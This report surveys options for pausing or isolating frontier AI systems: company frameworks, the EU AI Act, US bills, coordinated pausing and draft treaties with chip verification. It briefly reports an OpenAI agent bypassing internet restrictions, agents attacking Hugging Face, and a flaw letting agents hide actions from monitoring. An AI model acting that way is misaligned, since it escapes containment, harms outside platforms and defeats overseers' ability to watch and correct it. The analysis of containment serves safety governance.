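# Pausing or Quarantining Capable AI Systems: Options, Historical Record and Failure Modes

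## What temporary containment means and how it can fail

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable AI models after one of them gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days of repairs and security tests, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

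That halt was an example of temporary containment, meaning any time-limited restriction on what an AI system can reach, or on its training, use or release. Such measures range from cutting one model off from a network for a few hours to an international ban on training anything stronger than today's systems. Any of them can fail by not holding while in force or by not ending when it should.

Isolation means running a model where it cannot reach outside networks, systems or people except through controlled channels. Engineers call such an environment a sandbox, and some writers call isolation quarantine, a term borrowed from disease control. A pause is a halt to a named activity (training, internal use, release or research) that those imposing it intend to lift. Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, starting with chosen users or reduced functions. A developer can combine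 these measures or apply them to only some of its work. For example, it can keep training an isolated model, or pause training while still selling its existing models. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far.

### Where in a model's life a measure can act

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust through training. In the first stage, pretraining, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The resulting model has broad knowledge but little practice at carrying out tasks. Halting training at this stage prevents a more capable model from being created, and outsiders have some chance of noticing whether the work has stopped because it needs so many chips.

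The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer sets the model tasks and rewards success. The tasks often involve tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code, so the model acts on other software while still in training. Isolation therefore matters long before the model is released to customers. The incident that led to OpenAI's September halt happened at this stage.

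During evaluation, staff or outside testers probe the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. This is called red-teaming when they act as attackers. Evaluation is awkward to pause because it provides the evidence for deciding whether to lift the pause. For this reason, OpenAI continued some testing during its September halt, using teams of AI agents to try to break out of OpenAI's research environments.

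Employees then start using the model internally for coding and research, often well before its release. The public cannot see this work, and the model may have access to the company's own systems while doing it. Pausing only the release does not stop this internal use.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, which it can later narrow or withdraw, or it can publish the parameters, making an open-weight model that nobody can recall. Staged release is therefore reversible only if the developer has kept the parameters to itself.

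OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses broader stages and matches safeguards to each: sandboxes during research, alignment tests (checks that a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. The company is describing its own practice, but the division is useful because a safeguard designed for customer use does nothing about a model that misbehaves in training.

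### Whom a measure can bind

The smallest unit a developer can pause is a workload, a single computing job such as one training run. OpenAI paused work partly at this level in the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It stopped reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested the safeguards with smaller training runs and evaluations. It said the pause "did not halt all research" and described some workloads resuming before others. A company can therefore be reported as "pausing" while a good deal of its work continues.

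A measure can also apply to only one model. OpenAI said in September that it would never resume training the model that had got around its network restrictions, though it intended the halt on its other models to be temporary (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

A single company can commit to a company-wide pause. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on a 2023 debate about AI pauses hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, notes that the leading lab could in theory pause alone and use its lead over rivals to do safety work. Such a pause can last only until rivals catch up. An industry-wide pause removes that limit, provided that rivals can check each other's compliance. A country can also require companies that didn't volunteer to pause.

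The people in that debate agreed on almost nothing except the rough outline of a successful government pause. Participating states would ban frontier models, perhaps defined as those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4. They would also monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out. Widening a measure leaves fewer places where the forbidden work can continue, but more people have to agree to it and be monitored. Wider measures also take longer to arrange, since a company can stop its own training run the same day but a treaty takes years.

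### Containing the developer instead of the system

Isolation requires an existing system. If the worry is about a model that nobody has trained yet, restrictions can only apply to the people who might train it.

A research ban forbids particular experiments or methods. A limit on computing power caps the number of chips a developer may hold or the number of calculations used in one training run. Secured premises confine the work to guarded buildings and networks with vetted staff, to prevent theft of the model and protect outsiders from it. Licensing puts the burden of proof on developers, who may not train or release a system above some threshold until a regulator agrees. David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems quickly and examine frontier models for signs of danger. Tests might cover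 a model's ability to hack computers or spread copies of itself.

These instruments can act before a dangerous system exists, and one rule can cover many systems at once. Their weakness is in how they define which systems are covered. Training methods become more efficient every year, so a fixed limit on computing power allows increasingly capable models. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, expected developers to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them better. She also expected safety research to slow down if it needed government approval, which would be a serious drawback for a measure meant mainly to give that research time. How serious would depend on the regulator, and nobody could identify one in 2023.

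### Five design choices and the 2023 open letter

Five choices describe any of these measures. The trigger is the finding or event that starts it. The scope is the set of activities, systems and people it covers. The decision-maker is whoever may start, extend or lift it. The exit condition is what must be true before anyone relaxes or lifts it. The default at expiry is whether the measure lapses or continues if nobody decides. People who want to extend a pause need a new decision if it lapses by default, whereas people who want to resume work need one if it continues.

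The best-known pause proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), leaves several of these choices unresolved. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

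The institute cited an "out-of-control race" between labs and the arrival of systems that could compete with humans at general tasks, rather than a specific accident or test result. Its judgement that the time had come for a pause may have been fair, but it doesn't give anyone a way to tell when a second pause would be due. Critics also thought the timing was bad. One objection in *Pause For Thought* is that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a pause starting immediately would have stopped very little.

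The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, was clearest about what the pause would exempt, which was products already on the market and most AI research. It described the labs affected as "a very small pool of actors". Because it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and applying the pause above a threshold, but gave no figure. The pause covered only training, so a lab that had already finished a stronger model could have gone on evaluating it, using it internally and selling it.

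The labs themselves were to decide on the pause, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how verification would work. The letter also gave no named body the authority to declare that the pause had begun or that a lab had broken it.

The weakest part of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", is its exit condition. The letter called for a pause of at least six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and which would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute never made finishing the protocols a condition for restarting. In its FAQ, it conceded that the wider programme of coordination and new governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months",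 but also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Both claims are plausible, but together they imply that a pause short enough to protect the leaders' position was too short for the work that justified it.

The institute's later Statement on Superintelligence, dated September 2025, by contrast, sets no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. These are real exit conditions, but the statement leaves open who would decide that a consensus exists.

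The 2023 letter does not specify what happens when the pause expires. A voluntary pause would therefore have lapsed after six months, and each lab could have started training again.

None of this was tested in practice, because the labs never stopped. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), the institute's review of the first year, found that AI companies had "if anything" sped up. It also cited a US executive order, an international declaration and the EU's AI Act from the same twelve months, though the timing is weak evidence that the letter caused them. The episode shows that a request with no one to enforce it failed to stop a handful of competing companies, but it gives no evidence about whether a pause would have held once begun.

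The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find a participant to argue for the six-month pause, and the alternatives mostly tried to fix one or two of its design choices. Supporters of a "surgical" pause changed the trigger and the length. They wanted to wait until just before dangerous AI arrived, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and then stop for slightly less time than rivals needed to catch up. A two-year lead would allow a pause of just under two years. The plan depends on knowing how close the danger is and how large the lead is, and perhaps nobody will know either at the time. Supporters of a "regulatory" pause changed the exit condition, so that training could resume once a competent agency existed to supervise it. Others wanted a total stop because they thought a deceptive system might fool the regulator, or that even testing it might be too dangerous.

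### Four ways to fail

A measure can go wrong in four ways:

- A leak: the restricted activity goes on elsewhere, or the system itself gets out.
- An early end: someone drops the measure before its exit condition is met.
- Persistence: the measure outlasts its reason.
- A bad exit: the measure ends in a sudden jump in capability or a renewed race, for instance because computing power and ideas have piled up in the meantime (an overhang).

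One failure can cause another. Belrose argued that AI progress in countries outside a pause would limit how long the countries inside it could hold out. As the outsiders caught up, pressure to lift the restrictions would grow, and a government in a hurry would find it hard to lift them gradually. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that a pause could last too long. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that had become permanent, and thought that an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, releasing the overhang at once, or need ever harsher international pressure to continue. The two worries call for opposite remedies, because making a pause harder to abandon early also makes it harder to end on time.

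### What each kind of evidence can show

Company policies, laws and draft treaties record intentions. OpenAI, for example, has committed itself to "slowing or stopping" work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but they cannot tell from it what OpenAI will do when stopping is expensive, and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

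Incidents show that a particular barrier failed. They are the strongest evidence on leaks but poor evidence on how often leaks happen, because the record contains only the breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said that they had not verified the fixes. A month without reported incidents in such a system is weak evidence that containment held. Disclosure also comes late. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October.

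History can show how long earlier moratoria lasted and who ended them, while no AI case is old enough yet to show either. Choosing a comparison is difficult, though. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe took nuclear weapons as proof that a pause could not work, since many countries had built them. Manheim drew the opposite lesson from the same record, because some arms treaties had succeeded and fewer countries had the bomb than would have had it without cooperation. They were partly using different standards of success, and a historical case is inconclusive until someone specifies whether the aim was to stop an activity or to slow it.

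Formal models show when a pause would help or harm, given assumptions about rivals, chips and the pace of research. For example, a model can be used to calculate how long a leader could pause without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but the size of that lead has to be estimated from other evidence.

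## When companies and governments may halt a model: the written rules

Most rules for halting AI models come from the companies that build them. By December 2026 the European Union also had a law that let officials take a model off the market. The United States had bills, a voluntary accord and two new proposals from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Company frameworks

OpenAI has two documents on when it will hold a model back. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

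The triggers in the regulatory document are fairly concrete. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sorts models into three capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests with preset score levels that indicate a model may have reached a new tier. Staff then weigh the scores alongside red-teaming and outside evaluations. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a new tier only because it could not rule this out.

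The rules are more detailed for some risks than for others, though. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for those on AI self-improvement, and has no tiers for harmful manipulation.

The rules for lifting a restriction are much looser. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". It gives no test for "sufficiently", though it takes advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group and sometimes from outside experts. It does promise to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that judgment, which helps staff know in advance when to reimpose a restriction they have lifted. OpenAI explicitly bars only deployment. Continued development and internal use also need approval, but OpenAI doesn't say when it would refuse.

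The Preparedness Framework is stricter on development. Its April 2025 edition requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the highest level, "Critical", until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had described the danger in some detail but had not yet written the standard that would end the halt. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework while a model called Astra was possibly at the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

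The 2025 edition also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic has gone further in this direction by dropping a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may end up leading AI development.

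This reasoning has some merit, since withholding a model prevents less harm if a similar one is already on the market. But it also makes the companies' promises weakest when the race is closest, which is probably when a pause would matter most.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote a separate document for California. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi took this as a sign that a lab will, if necessary, submit one text for the law and another "for real". That seems harsh on OpenAI, which openly says its Preparedness Framework goes beyond the legal minimum in places. Still, the split could leave the strictest promises in the document that regulators have the least power over.

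### Coordinated pausing

A single company's framework can react to rivals but cannot stop them. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme in which one developer's bad test result would halt the relevant work at every participating company. They had some reason to expect support, since 93% of the 51 respondents in an earlier expert survey agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme has five steps:

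1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or developing new biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and delays any scheduled runs. The developer also stops building and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use and holds back related research from publication.
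3. Other developers learn of the failure directly, from a public announcement or through a third party. They then apply the same restrictions to their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it more closely against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume the paused work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Steps 2 and 4 conflict slightly. Step 2 forbids fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on the model that failed, while step 4 lists fine-tuning among the ways to make it safer. A workable version would need an exemption for safety training. Participants would also have to agree not to release frontier models with open weights, since nobody could restrict access to them later. Developers would need to plan for interruptions, for example by lining up other projects for idle chips and not promising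 release dates.

The scheme is attractive because evidence about a particular model triggers the pause, whereas the 2023 open letter asked for one immediately. But Alaga and Schuett did not say what counts as failing. They wanted a very high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they also wanted to avoid missing a dangerous model. They left open how to balance these aims and what "similar" means. Two models might be similar in architecture, size, training data or computing power, and the criterion chosen could determine whether step 3 stops one project at each rival or nearly every project.

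They described four versions, which differ mainly in what makes developers comply. In the voluntary version, it is public pressure. In the contractual version, developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails. Finally, a law could require both the tests and the pauses, probably with fines for companies that refuse.

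In 2026 the industry had not reached even the voluntary version. OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Antitrust law is the biggest legal obstacle that Alaga and Schuett identified. Competition authorities try to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a pact among AI companies to stop training or hold back products could look like such an agreement, even if the motive is safety. The contractual version is the most exposed to this problem. Alaga and Schuett thought involving a third party could avoid some of the difficulty, presumably because the developers would have less contact with each other. A legal duty to pause would remove most of it, since each company would be obeying the state rather than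 an agreement with its competitors.

Companies still seemed to regard the problem as unsolved three years later. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. A formal assurance from a competition authority or a statutory exemption would help, but Amodei's call for government support suggests he thought the companies had neither.

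### Powers in European and American law

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal power to restrict a model. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

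The trigger is imprecise. The Commission can ask for safety measures only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level, but it can restrict or withdraw a model simply by finding the step "necessary and appropriate". The article sets no time limit for a restriction and no test for lifting one. The closest thing to a way out is a provision that lets the Commission make a provider's proposed safety commitments binding and close the case. The power also concerns the market, so it would probably not reach a company that trained a dangerous model outside the EU and kept it for internal use.

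The United States has no AI-specific federal law that lets an authority stop a training run or a release. In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The president's executive order on AI did not require testing.

Some members of Congress have tried to create such a power. A bipartisan bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would make companies build a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence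 to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A permanent ban needs no exit condition, which is one of the hardest parts of a pause to design, but it also rules out resuming when the evidence improves.

State law mostly relies on disclosure. California's act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and penalizes violations, but it gives no official the authority to halt a training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

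President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), but it adds no power to halt anything.

A federal law that barred states from regulating frontier models, known as preemption, could even reduce the number of authorities able to act. OpenAI proposed a federal regime in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress followed that plan, states might lose their powers before the federal regime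 had workable rules for when to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, but that the shape of any AI legislation remained unclear at the start of December and states might well move first.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He then outlined legislation with two mechanisms that would each temporarily halt some AI development.

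One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period to address recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explained that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. The wait would give human researchers time to study the new model before it influenced its successors.

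The 90-day wait has an unusually clear end, but its trigger is vague because Congress or an agency would have to choose how to measure "much more capable." A company that made frequent small upgrades might never trigger the wait if the law compared each model with the last one rather than with the model in use a year earlier. The older model could also keep helping with capability research during the wait, so the rule would limit the speed of the feedback loop without stopping it. Ninety days could also pass without anyone establishing that the new model is safe, so the rule's effect on safety depends on what researchers find and on whether the agency is willing to extend the wait if they find a problem or run out of time.

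Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research that aims to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). During the wait, it will use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that internal use is safe (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*). Amodei presented this trial and Anthropic's other voluntary steps, including a delay to the pretraining of its next model, as experiments, not permanent commitments.

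The other mechanism would let regulators stop the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Government agencies or licensed testers would first examine frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. This power would be much broader than the EU's power over the market. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would let an agency set the thresholds and, as Diario TI noted, proposed no values.

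Critics said the plan was too easy to satisfy and too modest. thezvi supported mandatory testing and audits but doubted that they would have "teeth", because a developer could game a risk report and nobody had explained who would judge whether a report was good enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Casar said slowing down was insufficient and renewed his call for a ban. The first objection seems more serious for a temporary measure, since a regulator with a wide power to block and a weak test for safety could end a block too early as easily as impose one.

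Later the same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because they think people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold, and they say the criteria for the first should focus on whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

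OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. OpenAI called it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a single number that developers already calculate. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different labs calculate it differently. Reinforcement learning can also greatly improve a model's ability to carry out tasks without much improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss a good deal of dangerous progress.

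The larger gap is enforcement. UA.News pointed out that OpenAI explained neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quoted OpenAI as saying that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. That is fair, but the proposal leaves most of the design choices for later.

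### Triggers and exits compared

| Measure | Trigger | Scope | Decision-maker | Exit condition | Default at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Model reaches "Critical" | Further development | OpenAI | OpenAI specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard | No end date; halt continues |
| OpenAI's regulatory framework | Risk above acceptable levels, judged partly by tiers | Deployment | OpenAI, with advisers | Safeguards "sufficiently" reduce risk | No end date; hold continues |
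| Alaga and Schuett's scheme | Model fails evaluations; no threshold set | Training, deployment, access and publication, including similar models | Developers, an auditor or the state | Safety thresholds, left open | No end date; pause continues |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | Access to the EU market | European Commission | None set; binding commitments can close a case | No end date |
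| Amodei's waiting period | Much more capable model; no measure set | Use in building successors | Legislature, then an agency | 60 to 90 days pass | Lapses unless the agency extends it |
| Anthropic's trial wait | Training ends on a model that advances the frontier | Use in capability research | Anthropic | 14 days pass | Lapses |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Capability passes a threshold without matching safety; no values set | Training or deployment | Regulator | Safety catches up | Block continues |
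| OpenAI's capability limit | Next capability threshold, perhaps in perplexity | Progress past the threshold | Not named | Sufficient safeguards, with monitoring first | Limit stays until raised |

Only OpenAI's two frameworks clearly combine a detailed trigger with a vague exit condition. The EU's law and coordinated pausing are vague about both, and the two waiting periods have precise exit conditions only because they last a set time. Where developers have written detailed triggers, the reason is probably that dangerous abilities are easier to test for than safety. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may have lacked the right tools or prompts, so OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound on what a model can do. An exit condition has to rely on this weaker evidence and on a judgement that the safeguards will work.

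The last column shows that most of the measures continue until somebody decides to end them, so how much protection they give depends on who decides. Under OpenAI's frameworks, the company that wants to release the model also approves its release, so a hold with no end date could end as soon as the company changed its mind.

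## Draft international agreements to halt frontier training

A company's framework binds only that company, and the EU can withdraw a model only from the EU market, so halting frontier training everywhere would need a treaty. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

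They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership but gives control to an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. Both must agree to any decision, and either can veto the technical body that runs the treaty day to day.

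### What the draft would ban

The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses (FLOP, for floating-point operations) and sets four rules:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval in advance and accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², they may train without oversight.
- Further training of a model that predates the treaty is banned above 10²³.

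The top limit is below the amount of training compute that leading developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not develop them much further. For a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. If the model showed worrying abilities, the technical body could pause the run until it judged that continuing was safe. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

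Enforcing a cap on training depends on an accurate count of chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster below the limit would be of little use for a banned run. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. The council could limit annual production so that no country stockpiled enough chips to race ahead after leaving the agreement. This would also reduce the overhang of computing power available for training when the halt ended.

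The most contentious articles restrict research. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which is too few for the treaty to require monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit or closely supervise work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery would stay legal.

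Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack or destroy its data centres by force, and it could do the same to another member that broke the rules. The drafters made this threat explicit because they think that deters better, but it also makes the treaty much harder to sign. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

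### How the halt would end

The treaty has no end date, and its articles set no exit conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest some in their commentary: a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. Lifting the main ban would take an amendment, so either of the two leading countries could keep the ban in force on its own. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a training limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

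A country could leave with 12 months' notice. It would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the other members could still act against it afterwards. The drafters admit that penalties may not be enough, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions.

The drafters present the draft as one way to carry out the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people had signed. The statement did not specify who would decide when its two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, had been met. The draft assigns that decision to the council. But its suggested conditions for ending the ban include no test of public support, so two governments could end it without asking anyone else.

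### Plan A: a pause with a restart date

A rival proposal would let AI become much more capable before a halt. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*. It sets out "Plan A", a year-by-year scenario presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

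*A short summary of AI 2040* describes an agreement in which each country declares its computing power and all new training stops for a time. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In 2035 they pause development at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to research how to make stronger AI safe. Development towards superintelligence restarts in 2040.

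That date is flexible. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a blogger who wrote some of the material but speaks only for himself explained that the restart depends on being very certain that the AIs are aligned. The scenario has this happen around 2040 partly to keep the story moving, and he would accept a wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advised it.

Scher and colleagues would prevent systems like those of 2035 from being built. Once an AI can do AI research, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. They also doubt that such systems would be trustworthy enough, or good enough, to solve alignment. Plan A would isolate the AIs in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model's parameters out would take decades, and have other AIs monitor them. Astral Codex Ten concedes that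 this would not contain a superintelligence.

Plan A rejects an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, because such a halt would probably fall apart within years or decades and restart the race, perhaps in a worse political climate. A longer halt also gives a secret project more time. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders can always shorten a long halt, whereas five years might not be enough. The two groups mostly disagree about whether the treaty or the safety research is more likely to fail first, and neither has much evidence. One of Plan A's writers said in the discussion of its release that Plan S "might even be better".

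### Checking chips and data centres

Both plans assume that the signatories will try to cheat. Inspectors would need to find the chips and then work out what the chips are being used for.

The largest clusters are the easiest to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably locate one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find, although their draft agreement sets the limit at 16. Finding these smaller clusters would have to rely on sales records, customs data and interviews with technicians. Plan A estimates that such methods could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

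*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to account for the computing done at a declared data centre. The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust to see whether the log is accurate. If it is, they can add up the unexplained hours and check that these are too few for a banned training run. A simpler approach is to limit the connections between chips, because training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions does not. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups.

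Some of this could start immediately, since inspectors can already count chips, install cameras and interview staff, and governments can protect whistleblowers. The cable limits would need only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to visit to check that nobody had removed them. But Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of development. Nobody had a computing facility that rival states would both trust to rerun secret jobs. Chips that can securely report their own activity were two to five years away, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues still thought reasonable in late 2025. To deal with the delay, the 2025 draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

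According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for Plan A is only one to two years away. That looks optimistic, because Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* describes a research field still developing basic components and pilot systems, and IFP, a US think tank, has recommended building a first fully verifiable data centre and hardware for testing verification tools.

The 2025 draft also has a political weakness that better chips would not fix. A member that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a search of its own territory. The country that requested the inspection would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft encourages members to use.

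### Why research is harder to monitor than hardware

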